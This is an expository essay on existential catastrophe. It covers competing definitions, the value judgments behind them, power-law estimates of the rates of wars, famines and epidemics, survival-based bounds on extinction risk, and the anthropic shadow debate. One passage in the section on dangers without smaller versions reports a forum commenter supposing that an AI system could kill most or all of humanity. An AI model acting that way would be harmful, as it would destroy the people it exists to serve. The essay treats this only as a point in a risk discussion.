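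She also doubts that Bostrom's and Ord's word "potential" adds anything. If it means the best future that is still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape leaves humanity's potential intact. If it means the future humanity would get by acting as well as it could, the dictatorship again causes no great loss of potential, since rulers who acted well would step down. She argues that the word gives the right answer only if it means expected value.

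Greaves's preferred definition adds the condition that an existential catastrophe must bring about the "permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". The word "permanent" excludes a far-fetched case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, after which life returns to normal. The total harm could match that of extinction, but Greaves wants a definition that focuses on the threats that worry people in practice, which would make the whole future worse.

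### Whether one has already happened

*Unprecedented risks*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo and Leo, cites Ord and calls existential risks "necessarily unprecedented". This is plainly right about human extinction, since no human could look back on it. It is less clear for other existential risks, because people could live under a permanent tyranny for centuries and write its history.

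If an existential catastrophe is defined by its actual results, one may already have happened without anyone noticing. A decision made a thousand years ago, for example, may have permanently closed off a far better future. Nobody could tell today, because nobody can see the lost future or be sure that the loss is permanent. On this definition, a critic can't prove that no existential catastrophe has ever happened, though the claim may be true.

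A precedent is easier to imagine if a catastrophe is defined by the loss of most expected value, because humanity could lose most of its prospects and later regain them. In an online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, one commenter suggested the eruption of Toba, a supervolcano in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, and claimed that only about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans survived. Another commenter doubted that the eruption had destroyed most expected value, given the world today, but accepted the reply that expected value is always about the future. On that view, if the chance of extinction was high at the time, a matching share of expected value was lost then, whatever happened later.

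The reply is correct about the definition, but Toba may still not qualify. The lower of Greaves's two thresholds requires the eruption to have made extinction more likely than not, and researchers dispute whether it even caused a population crash. Her requirement that the loss be permanent might also exclude it, since humanity recovered.

On plausible numbers, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 doesn't qualify as a catastrophe under this definition. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war between one in three and even. If we take the higher figure and suppose that such a war had a 20% chance of destroying humanity's long-term prospects, the crisis reduced expected value by about 10%, far below either threshold. Even if the war had been certain to destroy those prospects, the reduction would have been only 50%.

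Calling any past event an existential catastrophe also raises a technical problem. Everyone now knows that the event happened, so today's probabilities already reflect it, and the formula gives no further loss. Greaves calls this the "problem of old catastrophes". One answer is to use the probabilities from just before the event, which is also how people normally judge whether a past decision was reckless.

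On Bostrom's grid, history contains only partial precedents. Some harms have been permanent and others global, but no known harm to humanity has been both. He notes that genocide has wiped out whole peoples, including several Native American nations. Two world wars and several pandemics harmed people across the world, but humanity has recovered from them.

### Whose values count

Anyone who defines a catastrophe by lost value has to decide what is valuable. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a small and unrepresentative group has made this decision for everyone. They call the group's outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and say it rests on three beliefs: transhumanism, the view that it would be good to explore enhanced or posthuman ways of living; total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest possible sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, the view that in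 some situations the best choice is the one with the best expected effects on the far future.

As far as anyone knows, few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, and total utilitarians are a small part of that group. Cremer and Kemp found no survey of how many people in the wider population accept transhumanism, but 90% of respondents to a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association were men.

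Cremer and Kemp's best example is a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. On Bostrom's 2013 account this is an existential catastrophe, like extinction in a nuclear war, because humanity never reaches technological maturity. Many people would probably be delighted with that future. Ord's definition doesn't mention technology, but Cremer and Kemp think his book brings in much the same values, for instance by treating a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe. They think Bostrom's version has one advantage, which is that readers can see its values and reject them.

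Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then spend a long time working out what its potential is, in what he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp object that people can't protect their potential before they know what it is, or make the world safe without choosing between conflicting values. For example, a transhumanist sees slowing down technology as a danger, though someone else may see it as a safety measure. A review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also argues that some of these questions can't wait, because the answers affect which risks are worth reducing.

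Cremer and Kemp also complain that the definitions are too vague for a repeatable risk assessment, because they don't specify how large the loss must be or how likely to be permanent. Greaves's α would set the size of the loss if analysts agreed on a figure. She is content to leave α vague because she thinks the concept is vague in the same way.

Cremer and Kemp grant that most people would agree humanity should avoid extinction. But how bad extinction would be depends on one's view in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. On a total view, early extinction is enormously bad if future lives would be good on balance, because it prevents all the well-being in them. The implications of a person-affecting view are less clear. On this view, roughly, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist don't miss anything.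 Extinction can still be wrong on such a view because of what it would do to people alive at the time. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for example, argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause.

Philosophers who give far more weight to suffering than to happiness are less likely to think extinction is bad, and some writers think it would be good on balance because of what humans do to other animals. These views matter for Greaves's definition because she uses extinction as the benchmark for everything else. Someone who doesn't think extinction is very bad could still think a permanent tyranny would be terrible, but would need a different benchmark, which Greaves doesn't try to supply.

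Cremer and Kemp propose separating the ethics from the study of the risks. Philosophers would ask how bad extinction would be and which kinds of society are worth having. Scientists would study what makes global catastrophes and human extinction more likely. Two scientists could then work out the chance that an asteroid kills everyone without first agreeing on whether humanity ought to settle the galaxy. The separation might also make journalists less likely to report Ord's probability of existential catastrophe as a probability of extinction, as they repeatedly do.

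Some researchers already do something like this. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, quotes Bostrom's definition but considers only the risks relevant to extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord themselves advise people to say "extinction risk" whenever that term is adequate.

Purely descriptive definitions can leave out outcomes as bad as extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that such a definition might be useful in scientific settings that discourage talk of values. She replies that the only one offered so far is premature extinction, which doesn't cover a permanent tyranny or a permanent collapse. Cremer and Kemp would put tyranny under ethics, and suggest starting with the dystopias that most moral theories reject. But a permanent tyranny also has causes and a probability, and their two scientific fields would not clearly cover it unless it killed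 a great many people.

A researcher could avoid this problem by describing the tyranny in neutral terms, for instance as a single government that rules the whole world for at least 500 years. Greaves notes that anyone can narrow a definition this way to pick out the cases they think matter most, though people with other values may think it picks out the wrong ones. With a neutral description, historians could at least ask how long past dictatorships lasted and what brought them down.

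## What past catastrophes show about larger ones

Human extinction has no precedent, but historians have recorded many famines, wars and epidemics, and the larger ones are rarer. If their frequency falls with size in a regular way, the smaller disasters give some idea of how often to expect one larger than any so far.

### Eleven catastrophes since 1500

The most direct count of past catastrophes is AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He wrote a program to collect Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, then divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. He left out genocides because many of those deaths already appear in the tolls for wars, and technological disasters because they killed far fewer people. Eighty-five events killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Seventeen of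 them killed at least 1% and lasted less than ten years, and 11 of those happened after 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

Steinhardt's draft of the post, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists all 17 in a table. The 11 since 1500 are six famines, three epidemics and the two world wars. Four of the famines were in India, one was in China, and one spread across India, China, Brazil and northern Africa in the 1870s. Two of the epidemics struck Mexico soon after the Spanish arrived, and the third was the influenza of 1918. The ten-year limit excludes some enormous events, such as the Taiping Rebellion in China (1850–1864).

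The older death tolls are very uncertain, and Steinhardt admits that many are guesswork. He puts the toll of the An Lushan Rebellion in eighth-century China at 13 million, or 4.6% of humanity. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, give estimates from 8 to 36 million, but think the true figure could be about 1.3 million, a tenth of Steinhardt's. Historians long relied on a fall in the number of people recorded in the tax census, but the rebellion may have left fewer officials to count them. With 1.3 million deaths, the rebellion would not be on Steinhardt's list.

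Errors like this matter because many of the events are close to the threshold. By Steinhardt's figures, seven of the 11 events since 1500 killed between 1.1% and 1.3% of humanity. If the true tolls were a quarter lower, all seven would drop out and the rate would fall from 2% a year to less than 1%. Underestimated tolls would instead make the rate too low, by leaving out events that belong on the list.

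Records have also improved over time, and Steinhardt suspects that this explains much of the apparent rise in catastrophes in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. His reason is that even famines seem to become more common, when better farming should have made them rarer. Catastrophes have been less frequent since about 1950. The looser 0.1% list includes nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, but only one of each in the second half. He credits better food production and storage, which he hopes will last, and a peace backed by American power, which he fears may be ending. If large famines no longer happen, 2% a year is too high for the present. Without them, the rate since 1500 would be about 1%.

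### Extending the line

Steinhardt also gives a rate for events that kill at least 10% of humanity: 0.2% a year, or once in 500 years. He got it from a curve he fitted to the events that killed more than 1%. The deadliest event since 1500, the Second World War, killed 3.1% by his figures. Only two of the 17 events killed more than 10%: the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century, at 15%, and the Black Death, at 27% (on a toll that includes many deaths outside Europe). Two events in about 2,000 years would be a rate of 0.1% a year.

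The curve is a *power law*, which has the form:

P(X ≥ x) = C · x^(−a)

Here X is the size of an event, and P(X ≥ x) is the yearly rate of events at least as large as x. C sets the overall rate, and a determines how quickly the rate falls as size increases. If we measure size as the percentage of humanity killed, Steinhardt's rate is 2% a year at x = 1, so C is 2%. His rate at x = 10 is 0.2%, a tenth as high, so 10^(−a) = 0.1 and a = 1. If we extend the line to x = 100, which Steinhardt does not do, we get 0.02% a year, or human extinction about once in 5,000 years.

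A power law with a small a has a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the total harm. Human height doesn't have a heavy tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else of the same age. Aaron Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines Americans' heights following a power law with today's average. One person would be as tall as the Empire State Building, 10,000 would be as tall as giraffes, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Someone who met these people in random order would see a long run of tiny people and could easily conclude that giants don't exist.

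The figure of once in 5,000 years is doubtful. The formula has no upper limit, so it also gives a rate of 0.01% a year for an event that kills 200% of humanity. The real curve has to end by 100%, and it may start to bend long before then. For events that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, Steinhardt's line predicts one every five years, but the list has one about every 12. He suggests that many smaller disasters went unreported, or that the sizes follow a log-normal distribution, a curve that falls more and more steeply as size increases. If the sizes are log-normal, the straight line would exaggerate the rate of extinction.

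Killing the last tenth of humanity may also require something different from killing the first tenth. As Steinhardt points out, a pathogen that kills most of its hosts runs short of new ones to infect. A famine eases once there are fewer people to feed. For dangers like these, extinction is probably rarer than the line implies. But extinction might have other causes, and a list of famines, wars and plagues is a poor guide to how often those would occur.

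Even if a power law is the right curve, 17 events are too few to determine its slope. Applying the standard fitting formula to the percentages in Steinhardt's table gives an a of about 1.4 rather than 1, with a standard error of about 0.3. Values of a from 0.7 to 2 are therefore reasonably consistent with his data. The table below shows how often larger events would happen, starting from the same rate of 2% a year for events that kill at least 1% of humanity.

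| Value of a | At least 10% of humanity dead | Everyone dead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Once in 250 years | Once in 1,300 years |
| 1 | Once in 500 years | Once in 5,000 years |
| 1.4 | Once in 1,300 years | Once in 32,000 years |
| 2 | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 500,000 years |

The estimates in the middle column differ by a factor of 20, and those in the last column by a factor of about 400. The record of past catastrophes can therefore support a rough estimate for the death of 10% of humanity, but it can hardly support one for extinction.

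### Why the average of past epidemics is too low

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. Half of them killed 76,000 people or fewer, but the average toll was 4.9 million because a few were enormous. For epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, they found a tail equivalent to an a of 0.62. At that value, epidemics at least ten times as deadly are about a quarter as common, which is a much slower fall than Steinhardt's.

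Only about 25 epidemics were large enough to use for this estimate, and its margin of error puts a anywhere between about 0.4 and 1.7. Cirillo and Taleb tested the estimate by randomly changing every toll by up to 20% and by deleting up to seven epidemics at a time, and still found a very heavy tail. However, 20% is small compared with the uncertainty about events like the Plague of Justinian, for which they list estimates from 25 million to 100 million deaths.

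Cirillo and Taleb report that their findings also hold when they rescale each death toll to today's world population. For example, the Antonine Plague of 165 to 180 killed about 7.5 million people, or 3.7% of humanity at the time. The same share of today's population would be about 283 million people.

With a heavy tail, the average of past cases is usually lower than the true mean. Suppose one epidemic in 1,000 kills a billion people and all the others kill 10,000 each. The true mean is about a million deaths. But a list of 72 epidemics has a 93% chance of including none that killed a billion, in which case its average is 10,000, about a hundred times too low. In the other 7% of cases, the average is far too high.

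A power law has the same effect more gradually. If a is 1, events ten times as large are a tenth as common, so each tenfold range of sizes adds the same amount to the expected deaths. If a is 0.62, each range adds about 2.4 times as much as the one below it. With no upper limit on size, the expected deaths would be infinite in both cases.

Of course, no epidemic can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb handle this limit by stretching the scale of deaths so that the world population lies at infinity:

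stretched toll = L − H · ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

Y is the actual toll, L is the smallest toll included, H is the world population and ln is the natural logarithm. With H at 7.7 billion, the formula turns a toll of 137 million into about 138 million, so it barely changes the toll of any epidemic on record. It turns a toll of 7 billion into about 18.5 billion. Fitting the curve to the stretched tolls and converting back gives a finite mean. For epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, that mean is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. For all epidemics on the list, it is 7 million, compared with 4.9 million.

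Cirillo and Taleb conclude that people should not compare an epidemic with car accidents or falls from ladders, because deaths from a new disease might rise a thousandfold next year and deaths from ladders will not. When they finished the paper in April 2020, they put the death toll of COVID-19 at about 134,000. Later estimates of excess deaths would place COVID-19 among the six deadliest epidemics on their list.

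### Whether large wars have become rarer

Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the centuries, and many scholars describe the decades since 1945 as a "long peace" between the major powers. If the sizes of wars have a heavy tail, it is hard to tell whether such a peace reflects a real change or luck.

Clauset tested this on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The data cover only battle deaths, which range from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. For wars with more than about 7,000 deaths, he found a power law with an a of 0.53, so about 30% of the wars that reach a given toll in this range also reach ten times that toll. New wars began every 1.9 years on average, with no clear pattern in the timing. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, had proposed much the same model in the 1940s,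 in which the rate and typical sizes of wars never change.

Clauset then asked how surprising the long peace would be if Richardson was right. He called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths. From 1914 to 1939 a large war began every 2.7 years on average, but from 1940 to 2003 only one began every 12.8 years. He kept the real starting dates of all 95 wars, gave each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes, and repeated this many times. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the real one. Clauset estimates that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years before it counted as statistically significant evidence of a change. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, it would take only a few decades less. (Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has since led to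 a war far above his threshold.)

Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar result with a much longer and rougher record of 565 conflicts since AD 1, including civil wars and the mass killings of dictators such as Stalin. Their tail is equivalent to an a of about 0.67. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people were 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied widely. If such conflicts happen at random at that rate, the chance of going sixty years without one is better than even. They also estimate that the true mean toll of a conflict is at least 1.6 times the recorded average, and up to 7.5 times, depending on the smallest conflict included. The average tolls of wars before and after 1945 are therefore both unreliable, and the later one is more likely to be too low because a short period is more likely to miss the largest wars.

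Critics also object to Pinker's use of deaths as a share of the world population. Clauset argues that this assumes wars grow in proportion to the number of people alive, which would mean that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen deadlier. The population has grown so fast in the last 200 years that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. But the share is the right measure for someone who wants to know their own chance of dying in a war, or whether a war could kill 10% of humanity. Cirillo and Taleb analyzed war deaths with and without dividing by population and found no clear trend either way.

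These results undermine the claim that the statistics of war prove a decline, but they don't show that war is as likely as ever, because a test that needs another century of peace to detect a change can't rule one out now. Clauset accepts that alliances, trade and democracy may have made war less likely, and concludes only that any change since 1945 can't have been dramatic. Cirillo and Taleb are less careful when they write that humanity has been "as violent as usual" for 500 years, since they say elsewhere that the data support neither side. Pinker also argues that kinds of violence other than war have declined, which neither study tests.

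If nothing has changed since 1823, Clauset's model gives a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any given century. Eighty years without one is therefore weak evidence that the danger has passed.

### Dangers with no smaller versions

Toby Ord puts the chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 3%, and gives a similar figure for dangers that nobody has foreseen. In a comment on MichaelA's Effective Altruism Forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Tobias argued that these figures are too high, because if they were right, we should already have seen several smaller disasters of the same kinds.

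A power law makes the argument more exact. Suppose the exponent a is 1 and there is a 3% chance per century of an engineered pandemic that kills everyone. Then we should expect about a 30% chance per century of one that kills at least 10% of humanity, and about three per century that kill at least 1%. No engineered pandemic has come close to killing 1% of humanity.

Several people in the discussion replied that nobody could engineer a pandemic until recently, and MichaelA applied the point to new technologies in general. As with the dam that has not opened yet, the quiet years before a technology exists are not evidence about how dangerous it is. Tobias's argument will become stronger if genetic engineering becomes cheap and widespread and decades go by without a serious incident.

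Another commenter argued that some dangers don't have common smaller versions. Only a narrow range of asteroid sizes would kill about 10% of humanity, while anything above a certain size would kill everyone. A physics experiment that ignited the atmosphere would kill far more than 10%. The commenter put AI in the same group, because an AI system with the means and motive to kill 10% of people would probably be able to kill the rest. MichaelA agreed about physics experiments but was less sure about AI. Some of the AI disasters people have described would kill everyone, but others would kill far fewer, and he had seen no strong argument that the first kind was much more likely.

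The same commenter pointed out that people learn about dangers that often cause small disasters, so the dangers still unknown are more likely to be the kind that cause no small disasters. That seems right, but as MichaelA replied, the lack of small disasters is also some reason to think there are fewer unknown dangers.

The commenter claimed that someone who used Tobias's argument in 1917 or 1944 would have been "wildly wrong", because the 1918 influenza and nuclear weapons were about to appear. Influenza is a poor example, since there had been many smaller epidemics and some larger ones. MichaelA thought nuclear weapons were a poor example too. The first bombs could not have killed everyone, and any full-scale nuclear war would have come after Hiroshima, Nagasaki, many tests and the Cuban Missile Crisis. The commenter later conceded that both examples were badly chosen.

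The nuclear example works better for the destruction of a city than for the extinction of humanity. The heaviest ordinary bomb of the Second World War weighed about ten tonnes, while the Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Someone in 1944 who knew only the record of past bombs would have had no reason to think one bomb could destroy a city, and no smaller atomic bomb had gone off as a warning. The first test was held in secret in July 1945, three weeks before Hiroshima.

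## What a long record of survival shows

Even when a danger has no smaller versions to extrapolate from, a long record of survival can rule out a high yearly risk, provided the danger was present throughout. Some researchers have argued, however, that survivors can learn little from their own survival, because if everyone had died, nobody would be around to record it.

### Estimating a rate from zero events

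In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. His *rule of succession* assumes that the chance is the same in every trial and that, before the first trial, every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After s events in n trials, the rule gives:

chance of an event in the next trial = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

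With no events so far, this comes to 1/(n + 2).

A record of n trials without an event can also give an upper bound on the chance of an event in each trial. If that chance is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. Statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper bound because a higher p would make such a record less than 5% likely.

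No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since August 1945. If each year counts as a trial, the rule of succession gives a chance of 1/83, or about 1.2%, that one will be used in the next year. The 95% upper bound on that chance is about 3/81, or 3.7%.

These figures show how little 81 years without a nuclear attack can rule out. A steady risk of 3.7% a year would make an attack about 98% likely over a century, yet the record is only just long enough to count against it. As in the dam example, the record is even less help in telling small risks apart. The chance of 81 years without an attack is 92% if the yearly risk is 0.1%, and 99% if it is 0.01%. The record therefore fits both the view that deterrence is almost perfect and the view that a nuclear attack should be expected within a lifetime.

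The estimate of 1.2% also depends on where the count starts. Starting just after Nagasaki leaves out the only nuclear attacks in history. If 1945 counts as a year with an event, there has been one such year in 82, and the rule gives 2/84, or 2.4%. Both formulas assume that the risk is the same every year, which is hard to believe of a period that includes the Cuban Missile Crisis.

For a new technology, the rule of succession is close to useless. Suppose people have used a machine for one year without a disaster. Counting that year as one trial gives a 33% chance of a disaster in the next year, but counting it as twelve monthly trials gives 48%. Both figures come mainly from the assumption that a 90% chance was initially as plausible as a 1% chance, and they reflect little about the machine. After 81 years without a disaster, both ways of counting give 1.2%.

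### Two hundred thousand years of natural hazards

Humanity's record against natural hazards is much longer. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to bound the yearly chance of human extinction from natural causes. Such a bound covers hazards nobody has identified, because our ancestors survived those along with the known ones. Adding up separate risk estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and other known hazards would leave them out.

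If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ (mu), the chance that a species survives for at least t years is:

chance of surviving t years = e^(−μt)

Here e is about 2.718. Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans existed about 200,000 years ago. At a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, a species would have about a 10% chance of lasting that long. At 1 in 14,000, it would have about one chance in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared these chances with those at a rate of 1 in 100 million, which would have made survival almost certain. They concluded that the true rate is likely to be below 1 in 87,000 and almost guaranteed to be below 1 in 14,000. (The 3/n bound falls between the two, at about 1 in 67,000.)

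The bounds in the table tighten as the starting point gets older. Each entry is the yearly extinction rate that would make survival since that point a tenth, or a millionth, as likely as it would be if extinction were extremely rare.

| Start of the record | Survival a tenth as likely | Survival a millionth as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
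| Moroccan fossils, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals, 588,000 years | 1 in 256,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The often-quoted bound of 1 in 870,000 therefore combines the longest record with the less demanding standard. It also treats the whole genus as the survivor, although several species of *Homo* died out during those 2 million years. One of the shorter records is a better basis for estimating the risk to *Homo sapiens* in particular.

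The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on what someone believed beforehand, so none of these figures is that probability. But only someone who started out extremely confident that the rate was high would still believe it after seeing evidence of a million to one against it.

Other evidence fits the bounds. The highest extinction rate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, or about 1 in 560,000 for a given species. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across strike about once every 6 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. One estimate puts large supervolcanic eruptions at one every 17,000 years, which is more frequent than the bound of 1 in 87,000, but the bound applies only to events that cause human extinction. Humanity survived the eruption of Toba, the most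 severe of the past 2 million years, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

These bounds apply only to hazards that our ancestors also faced and that have not become worse since. People who lived 100,000 years ago were not at risk from nuclear war, so their survival is no evidence about it. For the 81 years since the first atomic bombs, the same formula gives an upper bound of 2.8% on the yearly chance of extinction through nuclear war, about 2,500 times the bound for natural hazards. At that rate, the chance of surviving all 81 years would be 10%.

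Some hazards are partly natural. Air travel could spread a new disease to populations it would never have reached in the Stone Age, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The long record of survival still limits what someone can plausibly claim about these hazards. If a natural disease now had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the ancient risk by at least 14 under the loosest of these bounds, or at least 870 under the tightest.

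Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human technology probably poses a greater risk than nature, but they admit that this claim is more speculative. Their example combines President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war in 1962 was at least one in three with the supposition that one nuclear war in 1,000 would kill everyone. That puts the risk of extinction that year at about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest bound on the risk from nature.

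### If science needs a long past

This method may be subject to an *observation selection effect*, a limit on what can be observed because the observer has to exist. If a species takes about 200,000 years to develop language, writing and science, anyone able to date a human fossil will find roughly 200,000 years of survival behind them, whether those years were safe or extremely dangerous.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the worry matters by modelling four ways early humans might have become able to study their own past.

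| Model | How people become able to study their past | Effect on the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a constant rate | A chance event that is equally likely every year, such as a mutation that makes language possible | Looser by less than a factor of two |
| One step at a rising rate | A chance event that becomes more likely as the population grows | Small, unless the rate rises very steeply |
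| Several steps | A series of chance developments in tools, culture or language | Small, unless there are many steps |
| Fixed time | A set number of years, with no role for chance | Can remove almost all of the evidence |

The effect is small in the constant-rate model because the few species that reach science in a very dangerous world are those that develop quickly. Suppose the step to science takes a million years on average, but a species typically lasts only 1,000 years. Nearly every species dies out before it has any scientists. The rare exceptions usually reach science after about 1,000 years, so their scientists find a short record. Scientists who find a record of 200,000 years can therefore still conclude that their world is probably not so dangerous. Even if the step is extremely slow, the bound of 1 in 14,000 loosens only to about 1 in 12,000, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 to about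 1 in 53,000.

The result fails in the fixed-time model because nobody can develop science early. If science always takes exactly 195,000 years, every scientist will observe at least that many years of survival, so on this analysis only the last 5,000 years count as evidence. The 3/n bound would then be about 1 in 1,700 a year. Models with a rising rate or several steps give similar results if they also make early development almost impossible.

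Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such rigid timing implausible. If the extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, a species would have about a one in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. Someone who accepts that we were that lucky should also allow some chance that science could have arrived unusually early, and it would be overconfident to put that chance below one in 500 million. The archaeological record gives them some support. Modern behaviour such as symbolic art became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but signs of it appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago.

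### The anthropic shadow

Other researchers think the problem is much more serious. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) presents a simple model in which survivors underestimate the danger they are in. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) develops the model and names the problem. The *anthropic shadow* is the set of past disasters we could not find in our own history because they would have prevented our existence.

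In the model, a supervolcano erupts in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives an eruption with probability Q. Among the histories in which people are still alive at the end, the share that contain an eruption is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues take a period of a million years, with a 50% chance of an eruption (P) and a 10% chance that people survive it (Q). Out of 110 such planets, about 55 would have no eruption, and people would survive on all of them. The other 55 would have an eruption, and people would survive on five or six. Only about one in 11 of the planets with survivors would therefore have an eruption in its past, although the true chance was one in two. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the actual probability is 5.5 times what the survivors would estimate from their history.

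The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. For events that would certainly kill everyone, "Anthropic Shadow" concludes that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

"Anthropic Shadow" predicts that survivorship bias will affect risk estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and giant solar flares, to the extent that scientists rely on traces left on Earth. The bias has little effect on estimates of the risk that a black hole will pass through the solar system, because astronomers can make them by studying the stars. The Moon could in principle provide a separate record of impacts, since its craters erode very slowly. But scientists could not date enough of them, and most of the large ones come from a period of unusually heavy bombardment about 4 billion years ago.

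Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already looked for a way around the problem. They considered events that would permanently sterilise a planet, including *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Life on Earth has lasted nearly 4 billion years, but in their view this did not even rule out the possibility that a typical region of the universe is sterilised every 10,000 years and ours has been extremely lucky.

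The rest of the solar system provides evidence about some disasters. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole, and if one had, we would probably still be here to notice. Vacuum decay is harder to assess this way because its light would reach us at the same moment as the destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier, before the destruction reached them.

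Tegmark and Bostrom started from a simulation of how many habitable planets form at each time t after the Big Bang. They multiplied each number by e^(−t/τ), the chance that a region survives until then, where τ (tau) is the average time before a catastrophe. The unknown time that observers take to evolve after their planet forms cancels out. If τ were less than 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as Earth did. This sets a lower limit on τ of 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, 1.6 billion at 99% and 1.1 billion at 99.9%. They excluded disasters that depend on new technology, such as nuclear war or an attack with engineered microbes.

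### Why survival still counts as evidence

Suppose the chance of an event that sterilises the planet is either 1% or 50% in each period, that both hypotheses are equally plausible at the start, and that life then survives ten periods.

| | Risk of 1% per period | Risk of 50% per period |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving ten periods | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| Probability of the hypothesis, counting survival as evidence | 99.9% | 0.1% |
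| Probability of the hypothesis, taking survival for granted | 50% | 50% |

Someone who counts survival as evidence should expect a risk of about 1% in the next period, compared with about 25% for someone who takes survival for granted because nobody could have observed anything else.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survival is evidence like any other and that the anthropic shadow makes no difference to estimates of risk. He reasons that long survival is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare, but that, given that life has survived, the record probably contains fewer such events than the true rate would suggest. In his view, these two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a good guide to the true rate if the record is long enough.

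We can see the cancellation in the numbers that Ćirković and colleagues used. Suppose people look back over 11 periods, find exactly one eruption, and know that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. They compare two possible chances of an eruption per period, one in two and one in 11. Survival through all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is one in 11. Given survival, finding exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely if the chance is one in two. Dividing 280 by 3.9 gives odds of about 72 to 1 in favour of one in 11, the frequency people observed.

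We get the same 72 to 1 if we ignore the danger to humanity and treat the eruptions as ordinary coin tosses. Thomas thinks the factor of 5.5 comes from answering a different question. If people already knew that eruptions had a 50% chance per period, they should expect to find eruptions in only about one in 11 periods of their own past. It doesn't follow that people who find eruptions in one in 11 periods should infer a 50% chance. That inference accounts for the bias in the record but leaves out the evidence that survival provides.

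Thomas defends this with two imaginary cases. In Barking Dog, Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. Each time his dog sees heads, there is a known chance that she barks, but she happens to stay quiet throughout. Because Jacob has counted the heads himself, her silence gives him no further evidence about the coin. If he had not seen the tosses, it would have suggested that there were few heads. A fatal eruption is like a bark. Once people know how many eruptions there were, the fact that none was fatal gives no further evidence about how often eruptions happen.

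One difference is that Jacob would still exist if the dog had barked. In The Martians, Thomas therefore imagines Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She studies Earth's history and learns exactly what Jack, who lives on Earth, knows about its eruptions. Unlike Jack, Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, but they have the same evidence about the volcanoes, so Thomas argues that they should reach the same estimate. The only thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

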